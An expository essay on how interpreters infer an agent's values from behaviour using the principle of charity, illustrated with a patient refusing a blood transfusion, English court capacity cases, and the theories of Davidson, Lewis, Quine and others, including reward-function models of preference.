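# Inferring an agent's values from its behaviour by charitable interpretation

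## Why behaviour alone does not show what an agent values

An interpreter infers an agent's values from its behaviour by attributing beliefs and values that would explain what the agent does and says. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. Doctors make such inferences about patients, economists about shoppers, and programmers about the people whose preferences a machine has to learn.

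Any action depends on what the agent wants, what it believes and how well it reasons from these to a decision. Many combinations of the three can explain the same action, so an interpreter who sees only the action cannot tell which is correct. Interpreters usually choose among them using the principle of charity, the rule that an interpretation should make the agent largely rational, largely right about the world and largely reasonable in what it wants. But the interpreter has to decide what counts as reasonable, so the result may partly reflect the interpreter's own values.

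### A refused transfusion

A man has lost a lot of blood. His surgeon tells him he will almost certainly die without a transfusion and almost certainly live with one. He shakes his head and pushes the consent form away.

The patient may want to live but believe, falsely, that the hospital's blood carries a fatal infection. He may believe the surgeon and want to live, but put first a duty to God to refuse blood. Or he may want to live and believe the surgeon, but be too frightened to think. His shaken head fits all three readings equally well, but the hospital would have to respond differently to each. It would have to correct his mistake in the first case, let him die in the second, and in the third calm him down and perhaps treat him over his protests.

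English courts have dealt with patients who resemble each of these men. In the High Court's *NHS Trust v T* (2004), a woman called Ms T had signed a document refusing transfusions, partly because she believed that her blood was evil and would turn donated blood evil too. Psychiatrists who had examined her over three years disagreed about whether she was capable of deciding. One wrote that she fully understood the treatment and the possible consequences of refusing it, another that her thinking was continuously disordered. The judge accepted the second view, though he acknowledged that the evidence was incomplete, and treated her belief as a misconception of reality. But Ms T's own statement said she feared that more evil blood would make her more likely to do evil things, so this reason for refusing came from a wish to avoid wrongdoing and had little to do with survival.

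In *Re MB* (1997), Miss MB wanted a caesarean section and signed consent forms for it, but refused the anaesthetic when faced with the needle or the mask. The Court of Appeal concluded that panic had left her temporarily unable to decide anything. A Law Society summary describes a 2014 case of religious refusal, in which the Court of Protection found that a gravely ill Jehovah's Witness had been capable of refusing blood, and that her refusal still applied after she lost that capacity.

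An interpreter who takes survival as the obvious good will lean towards the first reading or the third, because both leave the man wanting what the interpreter thinks he ought to want. Something similar happened in a 1996 emergency in Rochdale that the Court of Appeal later reviewed. A woman in labour said she would rather die than have another caesarean, and her obstetrician considered her fully competent. The judge, who had very little time and no psychiatric evidence, reasoned that a patient who could speak as if she accepted her own death could not be weighing her options properly. He took her choice itself as proof that she lacked the capacity to make it. The Court of Appeal questioned whether he had the evidence to overrule the obstetrician. The woman changed her mind and consented, which is equally consistent with a panic that passed and a firm view that gave way under pressure.

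An interpreter who shares the man's religion can explain his refusal without assuming that he is mistaken or panicking. The Jehovah's Witnesses' brochure *How Can Blood Save Your Life?* describes refusing blood as a moral and religious decision of conscience. AJWRB, a website critical of the blood doctrine, tells clinicians that such a patient is in all likelihood suffering a conflict of values, perhaps an unconscious one, and is also under outside pressure.

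### Values, desires and reward functions

So far, "what he wants" has covered several different things. In *The ability to value*, Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024) explain a value through the judgements that express it, such as that something is good or bad, important or trivial. To value something is to think it matters, whether or not one wants it. Values are usually stable, and a person can cite them both to explain and to justify a decision.

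A desire is a pull towards something, but a person can feel that pull while thinking the thing unimportant or wishing the pull would go away. This is clearest with cravings, as when Harcarik and colleagues imagine a patient who desires a drug without valuing it. He is addicted to the drug and takes it, even though he has concluded from his values that he should not.

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, and a person can have one without a value that supports it. Harcarik and colleagues also describe a severely depressed patient who refuses treatment because he sees no reason to do anything, and who does not care whether he lives or dies. He prefers inaction, but none of his values support that preference. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices suggest. The addicted patient's stated and revealed preferences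 would contradict each other.

To compute an agent's values from its behaviour, researchers represent those values with a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a score. A policy is the full rule for what the agent does in each situation, including situations that never arise. The planner is the process that turns the reward function into the policy, and it covers all the agent's false beliefs, bad habits and panics. Armstrong and Mindermann divide the problem this way in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

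Some invented numbers show how the three readings explain the same refusal differently. Suppose living scores 1 and dying scores 0, and the man's true chance of survival is 95 per cent with the transfusion and 5 per cent without it. On the first reading, he wrongly believes his chance is 5 per cent with the transfusion and 50 per cent without it. On the second, he knows the true chances, but taking blood subtracts 10 points from his score. On the third, he knows the true chances and loses no points for taking blood, but he refuses out of fear.

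| Reading | His expected score if he accepts | His expected score if he refuses | How he chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 0.05 | 0.50 | Higher score | Refuses |
| Religious duty | −9.05 | 0.05 | Higher score | Refuses |
| Fear | 0.95 | 0.05 | Escapes the needle, whatever the scores | Refuses |

The frightened man and the misinformed man have the same reward function, but their planners are faulty in different ways. The religious man's planner works perfectly, but the surgeon would not expect his reward function.

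Representing an agent's motives as a reward function also loses the distinction between desires and values. If a researcher fits a reward function to the addicted patient's behaviour and assumes that he chooses well, the function assigns the drug a high score.

### Why more observation needs an assumption

The natural response is to collect more evidence about the man's policy. The refusal shows what he does in only one situation, and the three readings lead us to expect different choices in others. For example, the surgeon could show him laboratory results proving the blood is clean. If he then accepts, the first reading becomes more likely, provided he changes his beliefs when the evidence changes. If he still refuses, he may be obeying God, or he may distrust the laboratory as much as he distrusted the blood.

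Asking the patient for his reasons helps in the same limited way. "God forbids it" may be his real reason, or he may be frightened and say it to the surgeon because it sounds better than admitting fear. An interpreter who believes him assumes that he knows his own reasons and reports them honestly.

Even if the interpreter knew the man's whole policy, meaning what he would do in every possible situation, that would not show what he values. Suppose he refuses blood when alert and accepts it under a mild sedative. He may value his life, with fear getting in the way until the drug removes it. Or he may value his religious duty, and the drug weakens his resolve. Both accounts produce exactly this policy, so no further observation of his behaviour could separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved more generally that, with a suitable planner, behaviour fits any reward function.

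Observation helps only once the interpreter assumes something about the agent's beliefs, values or errors. The judges in *Re MB* took Miss MB's calm choices as showing what she wanted and her panicked choices as showing an impairment. That was sensible, and a psychiatrist's knowledge of phobias supported it. But she had both consented and refused, and somebody had to decide which choices showed what she wanted.

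A recent change among Jehovah's Witnesses raises the same problem again, with new evidence. *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components* (Jehovah's Witnesses, 18 September 2026) announced that members may follow their own conscience on red cells, white cells, plasma and platelets. Whole blood remains forbidden. *The End of an Absolute* (Escandon and Wolfe, Bioethics Today, 2026) describes a move from a centrally imposed ban to something much closer to individual autonomy, but warns against overstating the change, since the teaching on blood itself stands.

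A Jehovah's Witness who would have refused red cells in August might accept them in October. If he valued obedience to God throughout, only his belief about what God asks has changed, and his earlier refusal never showed that he cared about red cells as such. If he had wanted them all along but feared his congregation, he would have behaved the same way. The religious reading of the transfusion case therefore contains a belief as well as a value. An atheist might class that belief as false, like Ms T's belief about evil blood, though the courts have distinguished between the two.

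### Three kinds of charity

Charity is the customary assumption. Donald Davidson and David Lewis argued that interpreting anyone requires some form of it, while in ordinary life it means thinking the best of people. Flowerree, in *Interpretation under Oppression*, separates three versions. Charity about beliefs favours the interpretation on which the agent's beliefs are true or well founded. Charity about reasoning favours the one on which the agent's beliefs and desires cohere. Charity about desires favours the one on which the agent wants good things, or at least bears no ill will. These correspond to three explanations of a baffling act, namely that the agent is ignorant, incoherent, or after the wrong thing. Flowerree's example is a neighbour who spends $50,000 on fireworks for a street party. He may be courting a woman without knowing that she hates ostentation, trying to show love for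 his neighbours with a display he expects to annoy them, or showing off his money. Flowerree admits that it is not clear which reading is the kindest.

In the transfusion case the three kinds of charity compete. An interpreter who puts survival first finds some fault in the man on every reading. The first makes him wrong about the blood, the second gives him a desire that the interpreter thinks misguided, and the third makes him unable to reason. An interpreter of the man's own faith finds no fault on the second reading, since it gives him true beliefs, sound reasoning and an admirable aim. Two people can thus apply the same principle with equal care and reach different accounts of what he values. Flowerree objects to charity because it begins with my assessment of what is true, rational and good, and then "measures the other person against me."

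Charity about an agent's reasoning is hard to separate in practice from charity about its values, even if logic is the same for everybody. The judges in *Re MB* defined an irrational decision as one outrageous "in its defiance of logic or of accepted moral standards", which makes ethics part of the test for irrationality. They added that irrationality does not by itself make a patient incompetent, and that a competent patient may refuse treatment for an irrational reason or for none.

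### A test for smuggled values

An interpreter reads his own values into an attribution if the attribution would change with his ethics while the evidence stayed the same. Suppose the surgeon had seen and known all the same things but had a different view of what is good. If he would then attribute different values to the man, his original attribution depended partly on his own ethics.

The surgeon's knowledge has to stay fixed when his ethics vary, because general knowledge about people is evidence too. He may attribute a wish to live to the patient because nearly everyone has one. That is a factual claim, which facts could correct, and the attribution would survive a change in his ethics. It would not survive if he made it because he thinks life is worth wanting. Comparing a Witness with an atheist at the bedside proves little for the same reason, since their ethics differ but the Witness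 also knows more about how Witnesses think.

Lynøe, Helgesson and Juth (2018), in *Value-impregnated factual claims may undermine medical decision-making*, argue that doctors' personal values sometimes pass as judgements of fact. Between 1946 and 1964, a Swedish woman could ask for an abortion on social grounds, and two doctors had to decide whether her account of her circumstances was trustworthy. Doctors rejected a large majority of these requests. Over the next ten years, the number of abortions rose considerably, although the law did not change until 1975. Lynøe and colleagues think it more likely that the doctors' values had changed than that the women had become more honest. They concede that the women may have begun to give more coherent accounts, so the doctors may not have been judging the same evidence.

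Another example holds more of the facts constant. Two women of similar age, both with incurable lung cancer, asked for deep sedation until death. Cortisone controlled the first woman's nausea but changed her face and body, and she did not want her family to remember her that way. Morphine controlled the second woman's pain but left her unable to concentrate on her books. The official question was whether the symptoms were treatable, and in both cases they were, but only with side effects the patient would not accept. The first woman was refused on the grounds that her nausea was treatable and that vanity was no reason for sedation. The second woman's request was granted. These are only two cases, recounted by one physician, but the difference is hard to explain unless somebody ranked reading above looks.

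In a survey reported by Lynøe and colleagues, Hermann and colleagues asked doctors how much their own values influenced their judgement of the capacity of patients who declined life-saving chemotherapy and wanted assisted suicide. About 26 per cent said "rather much" or "very much", 52 per cent said "rather little", and 22 per cent reported no effect.

Clinicians also question capacity far more often when a patient refuses treatment than when he accepts it, according to Psychiatric Times. They may do this without imposing their own values, since few people turn down treatment that would save their lives, and an unusual choice is some evidence of a mistake. But when the High Court ruled on Ms T, it quoted guidance from an earlier case, *Re B*, that warns doctors against concluding more than this, because a refusal "may reflect a difference in values rather than an absence of competence".

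One psychiatrist interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* reported a much lower threshold than many colleagues for judging a patient capable, and attributed this to possibly valuing autonomy more than they did. A finding about capacity does not itself establish what a patient values, but it decides how the hospital will interpret his refusal of treatment. The refusal counts as a statement of what matters to him if this psychiatrist finds him capable, but it may count as a symptom if a stricter colleague examines him and finds him incapable.

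## The philosophical case that interpretation needs charity

Philosophers first used charity to work out what a speaker's words mean, and only later to work out what the speaker wants. Neil Wilson named the principle in a 1959 article, "Substances without Substrata". He imagined a man called Charles who makes five statements about somebody he calls Caesar: that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, met a violent death on the Ides of March, overused the ablative absolute (a Latin construction), and married Boadicea. Wilson's rule is that Charles means whichever person makes the largest number of his statements true. Julius Caesar makes four of them true, while Boadicea's real husband, Prasutagus, makes only the last true. So Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

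Wilson's interpreter already understands everything Charles says except one name. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, defends a version of Wilson's principle and distinguishes it from the principles of W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson, whose interpreters start out understanding much less of what a speaker says.

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist working with a speaker of a language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit", because that is what she would have said herself, and then tests her guess. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the story (*The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*), she has worked out that "Evet" means yes and "York" means no, so she can point at things and ask "Gavagai?" The speaker answers "Evet" for another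 rabbit and "York" for an owl. These answers support "rabbit" and "undetached part of a rabbit" equally well, since wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. Quine concluded that no fact settles which translation is right.

The linguist has assumed that the speaker notices roughly what she notices. Quine was more explicit about logic. If the linguist's translation has the speaker agreeing to "it is raining and it is not raining", she should suspect the translation first, because once the apparent silliness passes a certain point, a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker.

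### Davidson's procedure

Davidson, Quine's student, thought an interpreter had to work out a speaker's beliefs and desires together with the meaning of his words. She could infer what he believes from what his sincere statements mean, or what they mean from what he believes, but at the start she knows neither. Davidson called this problem radical interpretation. His 1984 lecture "Expressing Evaluations", included in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), describes a way to solve it that starts from what the speaker wants.

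The interpreter can tell that the agent would rather one sentence were true than another, but she does not know what either sentence means. Davidson starts with these preferences because they contain information about beliefs. Suppose a climber wants to see into the next valley. The valley is certainly visible from the harder of two mountains, and it may be visible from the easier one. For her, the easy climb with a view is best, the easy climb without one is worst, and the hard climb is exactly halfway between them. If she chooses the easier mountain, she must think it more likely than not that she will see the valley from there.

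Even collecting these data requires an assumption. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, ask how an interpreter could tell whether an agent picks a sentence because she wants it to be true or because she believes it is true. They find the question puzzling but set it aside.

Next, the interpreter looks for a word that means "not both". Call the candidate O, and write S O T for the sentence it makes out of S and T. If O means "not both", the order of the sentences makes no difference, so the agent should be indifferent between S O T and T O S. S O S would mean "not both S and S", or "not S". S O (S O S) would mean "not both S and not-S", which is a tautology, true whatever S is. A tautology is neither good news nor bad, so if the agent prefers S to the tautology, he should not also prefer S O S to it. If O passes these tests for every sentence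 the interpreter tries, she takes it to mean "not both", and she can define "and", "or" and "not" in terms of it.

This is the first step that clearly depends on charity. An agent who preferred both "it will rain" and "it will not rain" to a tautology would fail the test even if O did mean "not both" in his language. The interpreter has to assume that he rarely or never has such preferences. She is assuming coherence, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* lists as one of Davidson's two principles of charity, alongside correspondence.

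Once she can recognise "not", the interpreter can use Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to find out how strongly the agent believes and wants things. Frank Ramsey had earlier done something similar with bets, but an interpreter cannot explain a bet to someone whose language she does not speak. Jeffrey scores each sentence by how welcome the news of its truth would be, with a tautology at 0. If P is the probability the agent gives a sentence and D is its score, or desirability, then a sentence and its negation must balance:

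P(S) × D(S) + P(not-S) × D(not-S) = 0

Davidson compares "There is no nuclear war tomorrow" with "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow". Suppose, using invented numbers, that each has a desirability of 1, while the falsity of the first has a desirability of −999 and the falsity of the second −0.001. The equation then gives a probability of 0.999 to there being no war and about 0.001 to finding the quarter. The interpreter observes only that the agent wants the two sentences to be true equally strongly and dreads the falsity of the first far more, but this is enough to show that he thinks the first more likely. Further comparisons yield a scale. This again assumes coherence, since the equation holds only for an agent whose preferences fit together as Jeffrey's theory requires.

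The interpreter again assumes coherence when she looks for patterns of inference that the agent rarely departs from. She uses these patterns to identify words such as "all" and "some" and to sort the remaining words into names, predicates and so on.

She also needs correspondence, to connect the sentences with the world. If the agent gives a sentence a high probability when, and only when, it is raining near him, she guesses that the sentence means "it is raining". Her guess gains support if he is less confident when he can hardly see the rain and completely confident in a downpour. It gains more if another sentence, which she has tentatively translated as "there is a patter on the roof", makes him more confident of the first. Throughout, she assumes that he is mostly right about the weather. If he were usually wrong, the same evidence would lead her to the wrong translation.

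Now that the interpreter knows what the agent's sentences mean, she can infer what he wants from the preferences she started with. None of these steps required her to find his desires reasonable, although Davidson concludes that interpreter and agent must share their main values.

Davidson wanted to show that an interpreter who assumes coherence and correspondence has enough to work out what a speaker means. He did not think anybody learns a language this way. He argues separately that the interpreter needs these assumptions. He thinks a belief has its content only because of its place among many others. If a man said "it is raining" but drew no conclusions about clouds, wet ground or umbrellas, we would have little reason to think he had a belief about rain. Charity is therefore "the only policy available if we want to understand other people".

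Colin McGinn objected that an interpreter can see which objects affect a speaker and start attributing beliefs on that basis, without assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true. This weakens the case for making that assumption. But the interpreter still has to assume something about which objects the speaker picks out, because a rabbit's ear affects the speaker whenever the rabbit does.

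### Lewis and the facts about Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) gives his interpreter more evidence. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind. These facts include how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the charges of his particles, his history, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. From them we have to work out what Karl believes and desires, expressed in both his language and ours, and what his sentences mean. Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not advising real interpreters. David Chalmers has since raised the same question about AI systems.

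Lewis proposes six constraints on the answer, four of which concern language. Karl and the people he talks to should generally try to speak the truth and expect it of each other. Reasonably simple rules should generate the meanings of his sentences. His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, and his beliefs and desires should be the same whether expressed in his language or ours.

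The two remaining constraints matter most for his values. Lewis's rationalisation principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, we should attribute attitudes that make raising it the best option he has, which Lewis spells out as the option with the highest expected utility. (Expected utility is an average of how much Karl would like each possible outcome, weighted by how likely he thinks it is.)

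The other constraint is charity, which requires us to represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and "desiring what he ought to desire". Lewis openly applies our own standard, by which Karl should want what we want, or perhaps what we would want in his position. He answers the complaint that this is only our opinion by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

Lewis considers it crude to attribute our own beliefs and desires to Karl, so he suggests allowing for Karl's different life. We should be able to find one way of learning from experience that would lead roughly from our evidence to our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to his. We should also be able to find one set of basic values that would roughly produce our desires given our beliefs, and Karl's desires given his. Lewis says the match is only approximate because upbringing can change basic values too.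 For example, Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel.

The improvement can change how a surgeon interprets a patient who refuses blood because he thinks God forbids it. On the crude version, a surgeon who would want the transfusion himself has a reason to avoid the religious reading if another one fits. On the improved version, he asks what his own basic values would lead him to want if he believed that God had forbidden blood. If they include obeying a good God, he would refuse too, so he has no reason to avoid the religious reading. If he would put his own survival first even then, he still has a reason to look for another explanation.

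In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis says he was wrong to interpret Karl in isolation. He compares Karl to a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as storing the number 6099241494 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. A faulty calculator in the same state stores the same number, even though the state has different effects in it. Likewise, Karl may want fame because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most human beings, even if nobody would guess it from his behaviour. Lewis can therefore say that a terrified patient wants to live even if everything he does suggests otherwise. If several interpretations of human beings in general do equally well but disagree about Karl, Lewis concludes that Karl's attitudes are to that extent indeterminate.

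### Whether preferences could replace charity

An interpreter would need much less charity about desires if she could calculate both beliefs and desires from preferences. Representation theorems seem to make this possible. Each begins with conditions on an agent's preferences, for example that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the agent's preferences meet all the conditions, there is at least one set of probabilities and desirabilities on which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected value. In the theorems of Ramsey and Leonard Savage, only one set of probabilities fits the preferences, and the sets of desirabilities that fit differ only in their unit and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

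A theorem of this kind shows only that we can represent the agent as having these beliefs and desires. Interpretationists think the best interpretation of an agent determines what she believes and wants, so they can reply that this is enough for her to have them.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that the existing theorems cannot meet the interpretationist's needs, because each theorem leaves more than one interpretation possible, sets conditions that ordinary agents cannot meet, or uses information that an interpreter could not get from the physical facts.

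Jeffrey's theory, on which both Davidson and Lewis drew, leaves the interpretation open. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine an agent called Karla, who considers two pieces of news. One is that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career. The other is the same, except that the snow will fall in Copenhagen. Here are two accounts of Karla, with invented numbers.

| News | Probability, account A | Desirability, account A | Probability, account B | Desirability, account B |
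|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow in London and a successful career | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Snow in Copenhagen and a successful career | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Karla prefers the London news on both accounts, but she thinks the Copenhagen news more likely on account A and the London news more likely on account B. To get from A to B, we multiply each probability by 1 plus half the desirability, and divide the desirability by the same factor. This leaves the product of the two unchanged and preserves the order of all Karla's other preferences, as long as nothing she considers has a desirability of −2 or less. We therefore cannot tell from her preferences which account is right.

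This is awkward for Davidson, whose interpreter needs to know which sentences the agent holds true before matching them to the world. If holding a sentence true means giving it a probability above 0.5, Karla holds the London sentence true on account B but not on account A. Davidson accepted some indeterminacy and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. But the choice between accounts A and B affects which event we take Karla to think more likely, whereas the choice of temperature scale doesn't affect which of two rooms is warmer.

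Jeffrey's theory does fix the probabilities if the agent's desires have no upper limit, so that for anything she considers there is something she would like even more. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have such desires and see no reason why having beliefs would require them.

Savage gets a single answer by requiring the agent to have preferences even about acts that would lead to the same outcome whatever happened. One such act would have to produce the same result whether a meteorite wiped out humanity soon or humanity survived for another 200,000 years. No such act is possible, so no choice could reveal her preferences about it.

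James Joyce and Richard Bradley instead add information to Jeffrey's theory. Joyce adds facts about which of two things the agent thinks more likely, but these are among the facts the interpreter is trying to discover. Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can offer Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson see no way to offer her a choice between the conditionals. Davidson's interpreter could let Karla choose between sentences, but the test for "not both" would not help the interpreter recognise this kind of "if".

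Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, replies that Lewis never relied on a representation theorem. These theorems impose conditions to make the mathematics yield a unique answer. An agent can maximise expected utility without meeting those conditions, and Lewis did not think ordinary people maximise it perfectly. He required only the imperfect rationality that common sense expects of people.

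Lewis also didn't think we could read preferences directly from choices. In an example from Elliott, Karl is cycling towards another cyclist who is on the wrong side of the path. Karl's first choice is to change lanes, his second is to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and his last is to stop. But if he discovered that he could not change lanes, he might stop rather than carry on, because he might suspect that the other cyclist could not change lanes either. Taking away an option gives him new information, which can change what he prefers.

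Elliott says that Lewis looked instead at how Karl would behave after different experiences. Karl may be afraid of clowns even if he never sees one, because he would run if he saw a red nose and silly shoes. This gives the interpreter many more facts to fit, but Lewis held that more than one interpretation would still fit them. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, agrees that choices "radically underdetermine beliefs and desires" and argues that representation theorems give no good reason to think otherwise.

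Lewis closed the gap by limiting what people can intelligibly believe and want. He wrote that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". He also ruled out, at least as a starting presumption, a basic desire to live for an even number of weeks if one was born on a Monday and to live a long time otherwise.

Elliott's defence therefore saves Lewis from the trilemma by making him depend more heavily on charity about desires. Elliott acknowledges that Lewis only sketched these limits, and Lewis offered no proof that they would leave a single interpretation. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also doubt that an interpreter could apply charity to Karla's beliefs without first knowing how she understands her evidence and what she believed before she had any. Elliott answers that no part of the interpretation has to come first, because the interpreter looks for the experiences, beliefs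 and desires that together fit best. This avoids the circularity, but it does not show that only one combination will fit.

### How much irrationality charity allows

An interpreter who assumes too much rationality will explain away real mistakes. The philosopher Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett made this objection after a decade of experiments on errors in reasoning. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, distinguish five strengths of the principle:

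1. Do not take it for granted that people are irrational.
2. Do not favour irrationality over other explanations at the start.
3. Call people irrational only if you have evidence about what they are doing instead of reasoning correctly.
4. Call people irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never call people irrational.

They accept the third and reject the fourth and fifth. In one of the experiments they cite, subjects compared a hospital with about 15 births a day and one with about 45. Subjects thought an unusual proportion of boys was no more likely at the small hospital, but it is, because small samples vary more. In another, subjects read about a particularly squalid case of a person on welfare. Their opinion of welfare recipients fell by the same amount whether they had learned the case was typical or highly untypical.

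An interpreter looking for values faces the same problem, because she can make almost any choice rational by attributing another desire to the agent. Thagard and Nisbett mention critics of betting experiments who defended people's poor bets by saying the bettors wanted amusement or self-esteem rather than money. That may be true of some gamblers, but Thagard and Nisbett object to assuming it without independent evidence, since the interpreter would then attribute to a gambler who merely miscalculated a taste for amusement that he may not have. They admit that the case for charity is stronger for choices than for inferences, because nobody can rule out every hidden desire that might justify a choice.

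Being charitable about someone's reasoning can also make an interpreter less charitable about what that person wants. Thagard and Nisbett suggest that if we assume people reason well, we will conclude that they intend the harm they do, and so blame immorality for what was a failure of intellect.

Davidson can reply that rationality comes in degrees. He required an interpreter to find only enough beliefs sensible to make the foolish ones recognisable as foolish. In the hospital experiment, the experimenters could identify the subjects' mistake only because the subjects understood what hospitals, births and boys are. Thagard and Nisbett also object that we can understand the Nuer belief that swamp light is spirit without accepting any of it. Davidson could answer that we at least agree with the Nuer about which light they mean. According to Elliott, Lewis also warned against interpretations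 that make people too rational.

The reply preserves charity as a general principle but makes it less useful in a particular case. The man refusing blood is rational enough on all three readings for us to understand him. The hospital needs to know whether this refusal is one of his mistakes, and a principle that requires only overall rationality cannot settle that. Thagard and Nisbett's third level helps more. In *Re MB*, evidence of a needle phobia explained Miss MB's refusals, so the court did not have to assume that she was irrational or that she secretly wanted to avoid the operation.

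### Grandy's principle of humanity

Richard Grandy proposed an alternative to charity in "Reference, Meaning and Belief" (1973). He suggested that an interpreter should look for beliefs and desires that are connected with each other and with the world much as her own are. She should expect the agent to make the mistakes she would have made in his position.

In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only person with a real martini is a philosopher out in the garden, where Paul cannot see him. It is far more natural to say that Paul meant the man in front of him and made a mistake anyone might have made than to say that he meant the man in the garden, even though the second reading would make his statement true.

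Lewis's improved principle already includes much of this, since it has us attribute to Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. The principle of humanity also handles many of Thagard and Nisbett's examples well. Most people can imagine giving the wrong answer about the two hospitals, so an interpreter has no reason to explain the error away.

It is harder to apply to values, because the interpreter has to decide how much of herself to change when she imagines being the agent. If she imagines being the patient who refuses blood but changes only her surroundings and information, she keeps her own values and may conclude that she would refuse only out of panic. If she also imagines having grown up as a Jehovah's Witness, she may find that she would refuse out of duty. But then her prediction depends on what she knows about how such an upbringing shapes people, and hardly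 at all on her own values.

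## Whether charity about desires imports the interpreter's ethics

Davidson thought that an interpreter could never completely set aside her own values, however much she knew about the agent. In "Expressing Evaluations" he wrote of the person he was trying to understand, "I must also match up your values with mine". He added that the values need only match closely enough to "give point to our differences". From this he drew the much stronger conclusion that values are objective, which he defended in "The Objectivity of Values" (1995).

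### Davidson's argument for shared values

The argument has six steps:

1. What a desire is about depends on what causes it.
2. An interpreter can identify only those causes that she and the agent both respond to.
3. She must therefore take the agent to want roughly what the same causes would make her want.
4. So any two people who understand each other share their basic values.
5. People who share basic values also share standards for settling their disagreements about value.
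6. So judgements of value are true or false, whoever makes them.

Suppose a traveller sees a stranger touch a hot pan, snatch back his hand and shout. Many things helped to cause his reaction, including the pan's colour and the cook who left it there. She thinks he wants the burning to stop, because she would want it to stop. If she didn't assume that his desires were like hers, she would have no reason to think he minded the heat rather than the colour.

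The fifth step depends on a point about disagreement. Two people can disagree over whether an act was cruel only if they have the same act in mind and mean roughly the same thing by "cruel". Davidson thinks that whatever makes the disagreement genuine also provides the criteria for settling it. If neither ignorance nor confusion explains a remaining disagreement, he concludes that someone has misinterpreted someone else. He therefore expects people who know all the facts and fully understand one another to agree on their basic values.

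He uses "objective" to mean only that the truth of a judgement does not depend on who makes it. He does not think that values are objects with a location, and he accepts that what is right varies with circumstances. In an example he takes from Plato, it may be right to give a weapon to a man under attack by thieves, but wrong to give it to a deranged man who wants to kill himself.

Davidson admits that even the best interpreter "reads his own beliefs and standards of rationality into the minds of others". He denies that this is a bias, because a biased picture departs from a true one, and he thinks our only idea of what a person's beliefs and desires are "really" like is the one we use in interpreting people. The interpreter also cannot learn the agent's language first and ask about his values afterwards, because she has to match his values to her own in order to learn the language.

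He borrows an example from the travel writer Bruce Chatwin. Charles Darwin thought the people of Patagonia were brutes and their language was a series of grunts. In the 1880s a missionary, Thomas Bridges, found that the language had an intricate structure and a far larger vocabulary than anyone had expected. Outsiders who thought such people had no moral ideas had failed to understand them.

This defence works for the values every interpreter has to rely on, but not for the rest. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness and an atheist know the same facts about the man who refuses blood. Both have to assume that he dislikes pain and generally does what he thinks will get him what he wants, but they may still disagree about whether he refuses out of duty or panic. We can compare their accounts, so we do not need a view from outside all interpretation to suspect that one is distorted.

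### Whether desires get their objects from their causes

Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, sets out an objection to the first step. Davidson's interpreter can identify people's beliefs about the moon because those beliefs change with the moon. But a man may wish for a full moon on any night of the month, so the interpreter has to infer his desires indirectly, by asking which ones would make sense of his actions given the beliefs she has attributed to him. This requires a good deal of agreement about the facts and an agent whose attitudes fit together, but it doesn't require him to share her desires.

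The hot pan is a favourable case for Davidson, because burns regularly cause people to want the pain to stop. Nothing at the bedside regularly causes a desire to obey God, which is the kind of desire interpreters disagree about.

Robert Myers has defended the argument. In *Finding Value in Davidson* (2004), he asks whether it could work like Davidson's reply to skeptics about the external world. Davidson argued that nobody could be wrong about nearly everything, because an interpreter must find most of a person's beliefs true to attribute any beliefs to him. Charity about desires might rule out wholesale error about values in the same way.

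Myers developed the defence in *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016), written with Claudine Verheggen. As Ludwig explains it, Myers turns from desires to normative beliefs, which are beliefs about what counts in favour of doing something. The usual case for charity about beliefs should cover these too. Myers then argues that a person's desires, taken as a whole, depend on what he thinks he has reason to do. An interpreter who finds the person largely right about reasons will therefore find most of his desires reasonable.

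Myers supports the link between desires and reasons with the example of a chess player who wants to beat strong opponents. If a desire were only a disposition to do whatever makes the desired outcome more likely, the player would be at least slightly inclined to win by unnerving them. But he may have no such inclination, because he plays to develop his skill and unnerving people does not develop it. Myers concludes that the player's belief about why winning is worthwhile has shaped his desire to win.

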